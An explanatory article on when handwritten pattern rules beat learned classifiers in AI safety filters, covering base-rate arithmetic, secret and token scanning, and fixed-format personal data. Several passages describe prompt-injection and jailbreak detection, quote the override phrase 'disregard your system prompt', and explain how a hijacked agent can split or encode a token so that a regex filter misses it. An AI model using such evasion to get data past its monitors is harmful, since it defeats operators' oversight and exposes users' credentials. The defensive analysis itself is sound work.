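# Where Pattern Rules Still Outperform Learned Classifiers in AI Safety Filtering

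## Rules, classifiers and the questions that decide between them

A safety filter is a program that screens text entering or leaving an AI system and blocks, deletes or flags whatever breaks a policy. Most large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have filters because training does not reliably stop a model from repeating a customer's card number or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. Some filters are pattern rules, which are handwritten tests that flag text matching a stated string, format or list entry. Others are learned classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text.

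Recent research mostly concerns classifiers, with good reason, since they can catch a harmful request in words that nobody listed in advance. But a rule takes very little compute, always gives the same result for the same text, and can be checked by anyone who can read it. For some risks, it also makes far fewer mistakes. The choice depends on what determines the form of the dangerous text, how rare that text is, and what happens when the filter makes a mistake.

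### Kinds of pattern rule

The simplest rule matches a literal string. For example, a filter can block any command line that contains `rm -rf /`, a Unix command for deleting every file on a machine.

A regular expression, or regex, describes a set of strings in a compact notation. Suppose a company called Acme issues keys that consist of "acme_" followed by 36 letters or digits. The expression `acme_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` matches all such keys, including those Acme has not issued yet.

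List lookup compares an item with stored entries. A blocklist holds items to refuse, such as the addresses of known phishing sites. An allowlist holds items to permit, and anything not on it needs a further check.

A checksum test works on identifiers in which one part is calculated from the rest by a fixed rule, such as the last digit of a payment card number. A program repeats the calculation and discards any number whose last digit is wrong, which removes nine in ten random digit strings of the right length. Filters therefore usually find candidates with a regex, then use the checksum to reject most of the look-alikes.

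### Kinds of learned classifier

One kind of filter is a small trained model. People label thousands of texts as harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. Each score is a number, commonly between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses.

Shire and Kim (2026) trained such a model in *PIDS-Bench* to detect prompt injections, texts that try to override the instructions an AI system has received. It weighs single words and word pairs, and the threshold that worked best on their validation data was 0.518. A harmless question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717. A request for help writing a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) that resists hijacking scored 0.850, so the filter would block both. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would clear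 the question but still block the request, and it would let through every real attack that scored between 0.518 and 0.8.

The other kind is the LLM judge, a general language model that receives a written policy together with the text and decides whether the text breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which infers the policy from labelled examples and therefore needs new labels and retraining when the policy changes. With a judge, a video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it by editing the text. This flexibility requires more compute, and in some launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning of this sort. The company also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its judge.

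*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gradient among filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Rules are the cheapest to run and the easiest to inspect, but they work less well when an attack departs from known patterns. Trained models generalise better and need a good deal of data. LLM judges handle the widest range of attacks and can explain their decisions, but they cost the most to run.

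### Where filters sit

Filters can also screen a model's training data before the model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They ran a keyword blocklist over every document and sent those with two or more listed terms to a small trained classifier. About 92% of the documents passed the blocklist and didn't need the classifier, which used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. No user is waiting at this stage, so speed matters only because it affects the cost of computing.

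Filters on prompts and outputs run while the user waits. A prompt filter can stop a request before the model processes it. An output filter has to wait for the answer, but it can examine what the model produced, whatever trick elicited it. Wang and colleagues also describe filters that read a model's internal activity during the run. Nearly all of these are trained models, because a pattern rule needs text to match.

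The newest place for filters is in front of an agent's tool calls. An agent is an LLM that acts through software by running commands, editing files or sending requests to other services. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent in which a fixed allowlist passes tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and a model evaluates riskier actions. Users can add rules that forbid certain actions, and according to Anthropic these rules take effect before the model evaluates the action.

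These positions differ in how much harmless material passes through them. When a filter checks every tool output, nearly all of what it checks is ordinary files and web pages. This is why *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, treats performance at a very low false-alarm rate as the measure that matters.

### Four measures and one example

Four quantities help describe how a filter performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and it does not depend on the filter.

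People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, because both concern false alarms. The false positive rate counts them against all harmless items, and precision counts them against all alarms. The two are linked as follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000,000 messages a day, and 100 of them contain a live key, meaning one that still opens an account. The operator can install either a learned classifier or a pattern rule.

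| | Learned classifier | Pattern rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Live keys caught per day | 95 | 90 |
| Live keys missed per day | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms per day | about 5,000 | about 10 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 90% |

The classifier catches five more keys and raises nearly 5,000 more false alarms, or about 1,000 for each additional key. It raises so many because its false positive rate of 0.5% applies to 999,900 harmless messages. If one message in ten contained a key, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95%. As a rough guide, when the target is rare and recall is high, at least half of the alarms will be correct only if the false positive rate is no higher than the base rate, which here is one in 10,000.

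Security engineers have long known this arithmetic. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even with perfect recall, a third of alarms are false if one in 100,000 benign records triggers an alarm. If one in 1,000 does, only about 2% of alarms are genuine. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring alarms at that rate, which would make recall irrelevant.

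The same thing happens to current AI filters. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a classifier for self-harm content that IBM built. Its precision was 96% on a test set where self-harm was common, but between 30% and 38% on real contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project that collects training material from volunteers. Precision fell because self-harm was rare in the contributions. The published rates imply that between one text in 700 and one in 1,000 concerned it. The classifier's false positive rate was lower on the real material, at 0.2% to 0.3% compared with 2% on the test set, and it missed no true cases. The percentages are rough because there were so few true cases, but the size of the drop is what the formula predicts.

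Standard scores tend to obscure how many false alerts a detector will produce when attacks are rare. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained exceeded 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and recall, on test data in which about half the items were attacks. They recalculated its precision as 0.893 for traffic with one injection in ten and 0.070 for traffic with one in 1,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the traffic and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them.

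The same formula applies to LLM judges. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether judges can spot hidden manipulation in other models' answers, and precision collapsed when only 5% of the answers were manipulative. The results come from GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed. A stronger judge should have a lower false positive rate, but an operator still has to compare that rate with how rare the target is.

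Rules are not inherently precise. The 0.001% in the invented example assumes a key with a distinctive form. Shire and Kim also wrote a set of keywords and regexes for detecting prompt injections, as a baseline. On ordinary test data, every text it flagged was an attack, but it caught only 3.5% of the attacks. It also wrongly flagged 22.9% of harmless texts about security, which share the vocabulary of attacks. The false positive rate therefore depends on which harmless texts the tester includes, for classifiers as well as rules. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector's precision at 2% prevalence was 0.117 against plainly benign material and 0.039 against harmless material that resembled attacks.

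### Questions that sort a risk

Whether a rule can reach the low false positive rate of the example depends on the risk, and a few questions help to settle this before anyone writes code. Two extreme cases show how these questions work. One is an access token, a string that lets a program use a service without a password, so anyone who holds it can act as its owner. The other is a veiled threat, such as "I know which school your daughter goes to."

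*Is its form fixed by an issuer, a standard or a list?* The service that issues a token sets its length, its alphabet and often its first characters, so a short regex can describe every token from that service. Standards bodies do the same for card numbers. Whoever keeps a list fixes the form by naming each item, which takes more work. Threats have no issuer to fix their form, and a list of threatening sentences would be out of date as soon as someone rephrased one.

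*Can a program confirm the match without reading the context?* For some tokens, a program can use a checksum to test whether a candidate is well formed and ask the issuer whether it is still live. The message about the school allows no such test, because the same words are a threat from a stranger in the middle of a dispute and a kindness from a neighbour offering a lift. Any rule that catches the threat must also catch the offer.

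*Does the harm lie in the string or in its meaning?* A live access token is dangerous wherever it appears and whatever the writer's reason for including it. Context matters only in occasional cases, such as when a manual prints a dummy token that grants no access. Word lists for topics often fail because the harm depends on what the words mean. The best-known example is the obscenity filter that rejects the name of the English town of Scunthorpe because it contains an obscene word.

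*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) makes this distinction for the actions of AI agents. A lexical threat has a fixed signature, such as a private key written into a file, while a semantic threat looks the same as a harmless action. For example, the same command can send routine usage statistics to a company's own server or stolen data to an attacker's. To test whether more rules would help, Yang wrote an additional set for cloud systems and tried them on held-out examples. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in the three categories that depended on intent (databases, system monitoring and the software supply chain). Four LLM judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same examples.

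These figures may understate how well rules can perform, because a single author wrote the rules and the examples were mainly semantic attacks, the kind least favorable to rules. On a different set of 630 actions, closer to those the rules had been developed for, rules alone reached 95.4%. Better rules might also be possible. For example, a list of approved destinations would separate some of the harmless commands from the harmful ones, though it would not catch commands that misuse an approved destination. But whatever the percentages, a rule has to treat two actions alike if they look the same in everything it can inspect.

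*Does the writer want to evade the filter, or is the leak an accident?* A developer who pastes a configuration file into a chatbot has no reason to disguise the token in it, whereas someone who writes a veiled threat disguises it on purpose. The same token can also be leaked deliberately. An attacker who has taken control of an agent can have it split the token in two or encode it before sending it out, and a regex for the original form will find nothing. To test its own filter, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts at data theft, many of which use some form of obfuscation. An operator therefore needs to ask who is likely to produce the text, as well as what it looks like.

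*Who can change the format?* An issuer can change the form of its tokens, and a rule that nobody updates will then silently miss the new ones. But an identifiable organisation makes these changes deliberately, so the rule's maintainer can watch for them. A person writing threats can change the wording from one message to the next. Loosening a rule to keep up with variation rarely solves the problem. Axelsson warned that a more general pattern also catches more innocent activity, and at a low base rate even a small increase in false alarms is a serious problem.

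*How much harm does each kind of error do?* Whether a filter is acceptable depends on the consequences of its errors as well as its precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of calls from impostors, where many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to phone a customer back before a large transfer, but not if it is to block routine calls. It also points out that checking only high-value decisions raises the base rate among the items checked, which raises precision.

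The harm from a false positive also depends on where the filter sits. In training data, a false positive removes one document among hundreds of millions, so O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much. One of their filters discarded everything the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the main body of documents, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the resulting model. For Anthropic's users, a wrongly blocked tool call typically leads to one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. A chat filter that blocks a legitimate question outright gives the user no such alternative.

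A false alarm about the token takes someone a minute or so to check, or masks a string in an answer, while a miss can lead to the loss of the account. That would favour high recall even at low precision, but nobody will read the 5,000 alarms a day. Both errors are serious for the threat, because a miss may leave a family in danger and a false alarm may lead to a neighbour being wrongly accused. This is a reason to send flagged messages to a person who can read the rest of the conversation before anyone acts on them.

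## Detecting passwords, keys and access tokens

Security engineers use "secret" to mean any credential that gives access to an account or service, such as a password, an access token, or an API key, which a program uses to identify itself to a service. Keys and tokens often have a fixed format that a pattern rule can match, but rules almost completely fail to detect passwords, because people can choose any string and many choose one that looks like ordinary text.

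Leaks are common, and AI has added to them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counts 28,649,024 new secrets in the code that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million of them were credentials for AI services, up 81%. Code changes written with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public changes, although GitGuardian notes that developers still decide what to accept and publish. The counts come from GitGuardian's own detectors and include their errors. About 28% of incidents began outside code, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste credentials into messages much as they paste them into a chatbot.

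### A token designed to be found

GitHub's access tokens show what makes a secret easy or hard for a rule to find, because the company redesigned them in 2021 with detection in mind. Many of the old tokens were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f), which the regex `[0-9a-f]{40}` matches. But Git, the version control software that GitHub is built on, labels every saved change and stored file with a SHA-1 hash, a 160-bit fingerprint of the contents that is also written as 40 hexadecimal characters. A rule can't tell the two apart from the string alone. Since a large project contains many thousands of hashes and perhaps one leaked token, nearly every match is a false alarm.

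GitHub's new tokens start with a prefix that names the issuer and the type. A personal access token begins with `ghp_`, and a token issued through the OAuth login standard begins with `gho_`. GitHub chose the underscore because standard Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, does not use it, so a block of standard Base64 cannot contain `ghp_` by accident. A Base64 variant for web addresses does use underscores. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring its false positive rate down to 0.5%. It did not define the term, but the figure makes sense only as the share of alerts that are wrong, or one in 200, because 0.5% of all harmless strings would be an enormous number on a site that handles billions of uploads.

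After the prefix come 36 letters or digits, which gives the rule a character set and a length. One regex covers all five token types:

`gh[pousr]_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}`

The pattern requires 36 characters after "ghp_", so a manual that only mentions "tokens starting with ghp_" does not match. If a manual prints a dummy token of the right length, the pattern matches it, but a scanner can then reject it by checking the last six characters, which GitHub fills with a 32-bit checksum (CRC32).

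A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a string that ends in a random checksum passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. A string that ends in six random letters and digits passes only about once in 57 billion tries, because just one of the possible combinations encodes the right checksum. The test needs no network connection or access to GitHub's database. But anyone can compute a CRC32, so a correct checksum does not show that GitHub issued the token or that the token still works.

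These changes did not make GitHub's tokens easier to guess. The old format had 40 characters with 16 possibilities each, or 160 bits of randomness. The new format is also 40 characters long, but 30 of them are random, with 62 possibilities each, or about 178 bits. GitHub changed the format again in 2026, so the detection rule had to be revised.

### Scoring strings by entropy

Most issuers have not redesigned their tokens, and many secrets have no issuer. Scanners therefore also look for strings that seem random, and the usual measure is Shannon entropy in bits per character. The scanner counts how often each character occurs in the string, converts each count to a proportion *p*, and computes

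H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

with one term for each distinct character. A string that repeats one character scores 0, and a string in which every character is different scores the most that its length allows. This is not the quantity in GitHub's 178 bits. That number describes how many tokens GitHub could have generated, whereas a scanner sees only one string and judges it by its mix of characters.

Suppose the threshold is 3.5 bits per character, the default in Gorijala (2026), in *SecretSifter*, which describes an open-source scanner for web traffic. The password "Summer2026" has ten characters. The letter m and the digit 2 each occur twice, and six other characters occur once, so the score is

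2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 6 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.93 + 1.99 = 2.92

The scanner misses it. The SHA-1 hash of an empty file, which begins "da39a3ee", is harmless and scores 3.74.

| String | Length | Bits per character | Flagged at 3.5? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer2026 | 10 | 2.92 | No | Plausibly |
| SHA-1 hash of an empty file | 40 | 3.74 | Yes | No |
| ThisIsAReallyLongString | 23 | 4.09 | Yes | No |

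The last string comes from *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, in which Basak, Cox and colleagues found that an ordinary phrase and a realistic key could both score about 4.1.

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. A hexadecimal string has only 16 possible characters, so it cannot score above 4. With a threshold just over 4, the scanner would stop flagging hexadecimal hashes, but it would also miss every hexadecimal secret, including all of GitHub's old tokens, and still flag the phrase in the table. A string's length also limits its score. The maximum for *n* characters is log₂ *n*, which is 3.46 for 11 characters, so at a threshold of 3.5 the scanner misses every password of 11 characters or fewer, however random it is.

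Entropy works better as a second test on strings that have matched a specific pattern. Keys for Stripe, a payment company, start with `sk_live_` or a similar prefix. Basak and colleagues found that a scanner reported `sk_live_111111111111`, an obvious dummy, because the string matched the regex. The characters after the prefix are all the same, so their entropy is zero and even a low threshold would have removed the string.

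### Context words and live verification

Some issuers' keys have a fixed length and character set but no prefix. A rule for these keys can require the issuer's name nearby. Keys for Strava, a fitness service, are 40 lowercase letters or digits, so a regex for them also matches every SHA-1 hash. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, accepts a match only if the word "strava" occurs within 40 characters of it. Gorijala uses the same requirement for issuers such as Twilio and Snowflake. The SecretSifter scanner has 134 rules that check only the format and 52 that also require the issuer's name nearby.

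Requiring a context word nearby does not make up for a pattern that is too loose. TruffleHog had a rule for GitLab tokens that made the prefix optional and accepted almost any run of 20 to 22 characters near the word "gitlab". Basak and colleagues found that it flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the web address of a GitLab help page. Documentation about a service mentions its name often, so it is full of the context words these rules require.

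Live verification gives the strongest evidence. The scanner uses the candidate as the credential in a harmless request to the issuer, such as one for the account name. If the issuer accepts the credential, the secret is real and someone could use it now, which justifies blocking a message or alerting an engineer at night.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because many secrets cannot be tested this way. An outside scanner usually cannot reach a company's internal database to try a password, and it has no way to determine which service to test a random string against if the string has no prefix. According to GitGuardian, teams that attend only to verified secrets miss 46% of the critical ones. GitGuardian has an interest in selling a broader product, but the reason it gives, that many high-risk secrets have no automatic check, applies to any scanner. Teams can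 therefore use verification to rank alerts, but it is a poor basis for dismissing them.

Verifying a credential with its issuer also delays a chatbot's response, because the user has to wait for the issuer's reply. The filter can avoid this delay by masking anything that passes the format tests and verifying it afterwards to determine whether the owner must replace the credential. Owners often don't replace them. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

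### How scanners have performed

In the broadest comparison of rule-based scanners, from 2023, Basak and colleagues ran nine tools on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories in which two people had labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand. Of these, 15,084 were real secrets, or 4,457 after removing repeats. The table gives precision over all alerts, and recall as the share of distinct secrets that a tool found at least once in the right repository.

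| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | under 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% |

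No tool in the test was both precise and thorough. GitHub's scanner, which used patterns for particular issuers, produced few alerts and three in four were correct, but it missed nearly two thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found two thirds of the secrets, but they were hard to pick out among its 1.5 million alerts. SpectralOps was one of two tested products that used machine learning (the other was the unnamed commercial tool), so using machine learning did not guarantee precision.

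The researchers examined 50 false alarms from each tool to find out why there were so many. They blamed generic patterns and poorly applied entropy scores, but did not say what share of the errors each caused. Some rules treated any text ending in "key" or "token" as a credential, so they reported "testkey" and "sampletoken". A password rule reported `pwd`, the Unix command that prints the current folder. Another rule reported the header line of a private key with no key beneath it.

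Some tools missed secrets because they had no rule for a given issuer, and others because their regexes were faulty. GitGuardian's ggshield skipped all HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets. Recall also varied with the type of secret. Gitleaks found 99% of private keys but 41% of database addresses with embedded credentials, whereas TruffleHog found 59% of the keys and 98% of the addresses.

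These results describe the tools as they were in 2023, and most have changed since. The benchmark is also biased. Its creators gathered candidates with 761 regexes, so it omits any secret that none of them could match, and every tool's recall looks better than it would on all the secrets in the same code. The scoring makes precision look worse, because it counted a correct alert as false if the benchmark didn't contain that secret. Only 150 of the 15,084 secrets were passwords.

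Generic patterns can produce far more false alarms than genuine detections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, ran TruffleHog on a large sample of repositories from GitHub, GitLab and the Chinese site Gitee, then had security experts review 2,000 of the alerts. Fewer than 3.4% were genuine leaks. Two rules, for GitHub and GitLab tokens, produced 72.4% of all detections, and many of those were the hashes that Git assigns to saved changes. GitHub had set out to remove this confusion in 2021, but it was still common in scanners' output years later.

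In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) tested nine scanners on code that one organisation's websites sent to visitors' browsers. The code contained 194 known credentials. TruffleHog found 36.6% of them and raised only 8 false alarms, for a precision of 89.9%. SecretFinder, which relied on generic patterns such as 32-character hexadecimal strings, found slightly fewer credentials and raised 1,402 false alarms, for a precision of 4.3%. Most of these false alarms were identifiers that software tools generate when they package a website. Gorijala's own scanner had the best overall score, but Gorijala had known which types of credential this organisation used, so the result is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on other sites.

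The same study shows how much a rule-based scanner's recall depends on having the right rules. Gorijala added six patterns for the most common credential types in the test material, and TruffleHog's recall on a subset of 129 credentials rose from 7.0% to 49.6%. An operator who knows which services its staff use can make the same improvement in an afternoon. But all nine scanners missed 27 of the 194 credentials, which only a human analyst found.

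### Passing the matches to a model

If rules find most secrets but also flag many harmless strings, a model can discard the false matches. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, tested this on SecretBench. They gave language models strings that the 761 regexes had matched, with 200 characters of surrounding code, and asked whether each string was a secret. The best performer was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, after further training on 24,000 labelled examples. On a test set of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, it raised 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets, giving a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 97.5%.

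Half of the test strings were secrets, which is far above the usual rate. In SecretBench as a whole, about 15% of the regex matches are secrets, and at that rate the model's precision would still be above 98%. If the model had to read every message in the earlier hypothetical system, where 100 in a million contain a live key, the same error rates would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day and a precision below 4%. The true precision would be higher, because ordinary messages are easier to dismiss than strings that resemble keys. Even so, the regexes improve precision as well as saving computing time, because secrets are no longer rare among the strings the model has to check.

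Results would probably be worse in practice. SecretBench contains many copies of the same secrets, and Rahman and colleagues do not describe any step to prevent copies of one secret from appearing in both the training and test data. A model may therefore have recognised some strings from training instead of judging them. The 50% precision they give for regexes alone results from their decision to make half the test set harmless, and does not measure any actual scanner. The 97.5% recall also excludes secrets that the regexes never matched, which no later stage can recover.

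A classifier that does well on artificial strings can make many more mistakes on real conversations. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contained code. Regexes for words such as "CLIENT_SECRET" flagged 1,380 conversations, but many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to recognise placeholders, using 100,000 artificial strings, half made to look like real keys and half like placeholders. It judged 99.7% of a held-out set correctly. It kept 209 of the 1,380 real conversations, and a manual check found actual secrets in 111 of those.

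The classifier was useful because it removed 85% of the conversations and raised precision from perhaps 8% to 53%. But 53% is still far below 99.7%, and the researchers did not report checking the 1,171 conversations the classifier discarded, so nobody knows how many secrets those contained. Users had supplied the secret in 84 of the 111 conversations, and these contained 34 distinct keys, some of which still worked when the researchers wrote.

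The string and the nearest lines of code sometimes don't contain enough information for any model to determine whether a leak is real. A private key has an unmistakable header, so a rule finds it easily, but a programmer's test key looks the same as one that protects customers' payments. Wang and colleagues' Argus system uses several LLM agents, one of which can trace where else in a project a key file appears. In one case, it found that a payment module loaded the key, so it classified the leak as real. On 97 cases that TruffleHog had flagged, the full system reached 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall. When it could examine only the string, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 76.3%. The sample is small, and the underlying model, GPT-4o, is old. A newer model would probably interpret the surrounding code better, but it would still need access to the other files, which a filter on a single chat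 message does not have.

### Passwords and other secrets without a format

In all of these systems, a regex selects the candidates, so they can detect a secret only if a regex matches it. For a password, the best available regex looks for a label, such as "password" followed by a colon or an equals sign. It matches `password = "Summer2026"` in a configuration file, but it also matches `password: required` in a form, which contains no password. It misses the password in a message like "use Summer2026 to get in, same as last time."

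*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports results on CredData, a benchmark of 4,583 credentials, 53% of which are passwords and random strings of no particular format. The corresponding categories make up about 3% of SecretBench. Gitleaks found 88% of the distinct secrets in SecretBench but 24.4% of those in CredData, where its precision was 52.5%. The mix of secrets explains only part of this gap, because the software version and the scoring also differed between the two tests. CredData is difficult partly because its definition of a password includes short secrets with an entropy below 3.5, which a scanner with the usual threshold would skip by design.

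CredSweeper, which applies rules and then a trained model, did far better on CredData, with 91.6% precision and 80.7% recall. Samsung maintains both CredSweeper and the benchmark, which may have helped CredSweeper's scores. Biringa and Kul's own classifier scored higher, with 99.8% precision and 97.5% recall. However, its final layer has one output for each of eight types of credential and none for harmless text. It appears to have sorted known credentials into types, which is much easier than finding them among millions of lines of code, so its scores are probably not comparable with CredSweeper's.

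A model trained mainly on keys and tokens may learn that secrets look random, and so miss the same weak passwords that rules miss. When Rahman and colleagues reviewed their model's decisions, they counted it as a success that the model had ignored a login function that compared the user's entries with "user123" and "password", reasoning that real secrets are usually more complex. That decision is right for a programming tutorial, but in a running system anyone could log in with those two words.

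GitHub's current scanner uses both patterns and an AI model, according to its July 2026 post *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types*. The patterns, which are regexes with additional checks such as entropy, detect secrets with a recognisable structure, including tokens from known issuers, private keys and the connection strings that programs use to log in to databases. The AI model reads the surrounding code to look for passwords and other secrets with no predictable format.

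AI detection is not yet as reliable as issuer patterns. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, also from 2026, describes the precision of the company's issuer patterns as industry-leading and says the next challenge is to bring AI-detected secrets closer to that standard. It gives no precision figure for either method. But GitHub sells both and has no obvious reason to understate its newer product's precision, so its account is good evidence that rules were still ahead wherever an issuer sets the format.

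To narrow the gap, GitHub worked with Microsoft to add a further check by an LLM. A program extracts the lines that show how the code uses the suspicious value, such as by storing it in a variable and later sending it in a login request, and the LLM receives these lines instead of the whole file. A random-looking string is probably a password if the code sends it to a database as one, but probably harmless if it only labels a record. GitHub tested the check on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, and it removed 75.76% of them, against a target of 65%. The announcement gives the number of alerts as "hundreds" in the text and 1,500 in a caption.

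Because the test set contained no real secrets, it cannot show how many the new check would wrongly reject. A check that rejected every alert would have scored 100%. GitHub says detection performance remained strong but gives no number. The effect on precision is also unknown, because it depends on how many alerts were originally false. If half were false, and the check rejected no real secrets, precision would rise from 50% to about 80%. If it also rejected one real secret in ten, precision would still be about 79%, and an operator who watched only the alerts would not notice the loss. Anyone who adds such a check should test it on both confirmed secrets and confirmed false alarms.

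### Choosing a detector for each kind of secret

The evidence supports different detectors for different secrets, according to how much of the form an issuer has fixed.

| Kind of secret | What a rule can use | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Token with a prefix and a checksum, such as GitHub's since 2021 | Prefix, length, checksum | Rule alone |
| Key with a prefix but no checksum, such as Stripe's | Prefix, length, entropy of the random part | Rule, with live verification to set priority |
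| Private key | Header line and the encoded text below it | Rule to find it; a model or a person to decide whether it is a test key |
| Database address with a password inside | Overall structure of the address | Rule, then a model to remove placeholders |
| Fixed length but no prefix, such as GitHub's old tokens | Length, character set, a context word | Rule to select candidates, then verification or a model |
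| Password or home-made key | At most a label such as "password" | Model that reads the context |

For the top two rows, a chatbot or agent filter can automatically mask the string in a prompt or stop the tool call, because false alarms are few. For the bottom two rows, a warning is safer than a block. None of these studies measured a model that checks every message for passwords, without a regex to select candidates first, when few ordinary messages contain one.

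An operator can also make its own secrets easier to detect with pattern rules. GitHub encourages other token issuers to copy its design, and the same advice applies to a firm that creates credentials only for its own staff and software. If every internal key starts with a distinctive prefix and ends with a checksum, one regex and a few lines of code will find leaked keys in training data, prompts and tool calls. Detecting passwords that people choose will still require a model, but a firm can reduce the number of these passwords by replacing them with issued tokens.

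## Detecting personal data with a fixed format

Like access tokens, card numbers, bank account numbers, national identity numbers, IP addresses and email addresses have a form set by an issuer or a standard, so a regex can find nearly all of them when people write them in the usual way. Telling them apart from order numbers, dates and arithmetic is harder, because most are short strings of digits with a weak checksum or none. Their designers wanted numbers that people could print, type and read aloud, and did not expect software to search for them in chat messages.

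Engineers usually call such data personally identifiable information (PII). The term also covers names and home addresses, which have no fixed format. Most tools look for both kinds of data at once, so many published scores combine the two and are a poor measure of how well a tool finds card numbers.

### What a rule can test

| Identifier | Form | Further test | Typical look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
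| Payment card number | Usually 15 or 16 digits; the first few identify the card network | Luhn checksum | Order number |
| International bank account number (IBAN) | Country code, two check digits, domestic account number | Remainder after division by 97 | Almost none |
| US social security number (SSN) | Three digits, two digits, four digits | Some ranges never issued | Part number |
| IP address (version 4) | Four numbers separated by dots | Each number is 255 or less | Software version |
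| Email address | Name, @ sign, domain | The domain exists | Almost none |

An additional check after the pattern match matters most when the format is loose. A simple regex for an IP address accepts 999.999.999.999, which a program can reject by checking that no number exceeds 255. But 10.2.0.1 passes that check, and it could be either the address of a computer on an office network or a software version number.

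An SSN has no checksum. The US government never issues one that starts with 000, 666 or any number from 900 to 999, or that has only zeros in its second or third group, but about 89% of random nine-digit numbers also meet these conditions. A pattern rule therefore has to rely mostly on the hyphens and the nearby words. Some other countries include a check in their identity numbers. Canada and Sweden use the same checksum as payment cards, and a Spanish identity number ends in a letter determined by the remainder after dividing the number by 23.

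A regex can also include the surrounding context. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote a pattern that matches a US postcode only after a two-letter state code, as in "TN 38103", and masks only the digits. Their pattern for dates of birth requires "DOB" or "Date of birth" before the date, so it doesn't mask the employment dates in a résumé.

### The Luhn and IBAN checks

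Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, devised the card checksum in the 1950s to catch copying errors. It has three steps:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Payment companies publish 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a test number for software developers. Doubling turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

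To check an IBAN, the program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11, and so on up to 35 for Z), and divides the result by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1. A common example in documentation is GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. Moving the first four characters gives WEST12345698765432GB82, and replacing the letters gives 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

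The Luhn check lets through one random number in ten, because its total is equally likely to end in any of ten digits. The check that divides by 97 lets through about one in 97, because there are 97 possible remainders. The table starts from 10,000 random 16-digit numbers.

| Test | Numbers that pass |
|---|---|
| Begins like a Visa or Mastercard number | About 2,000 |
| Luhn check | About 1,000 |
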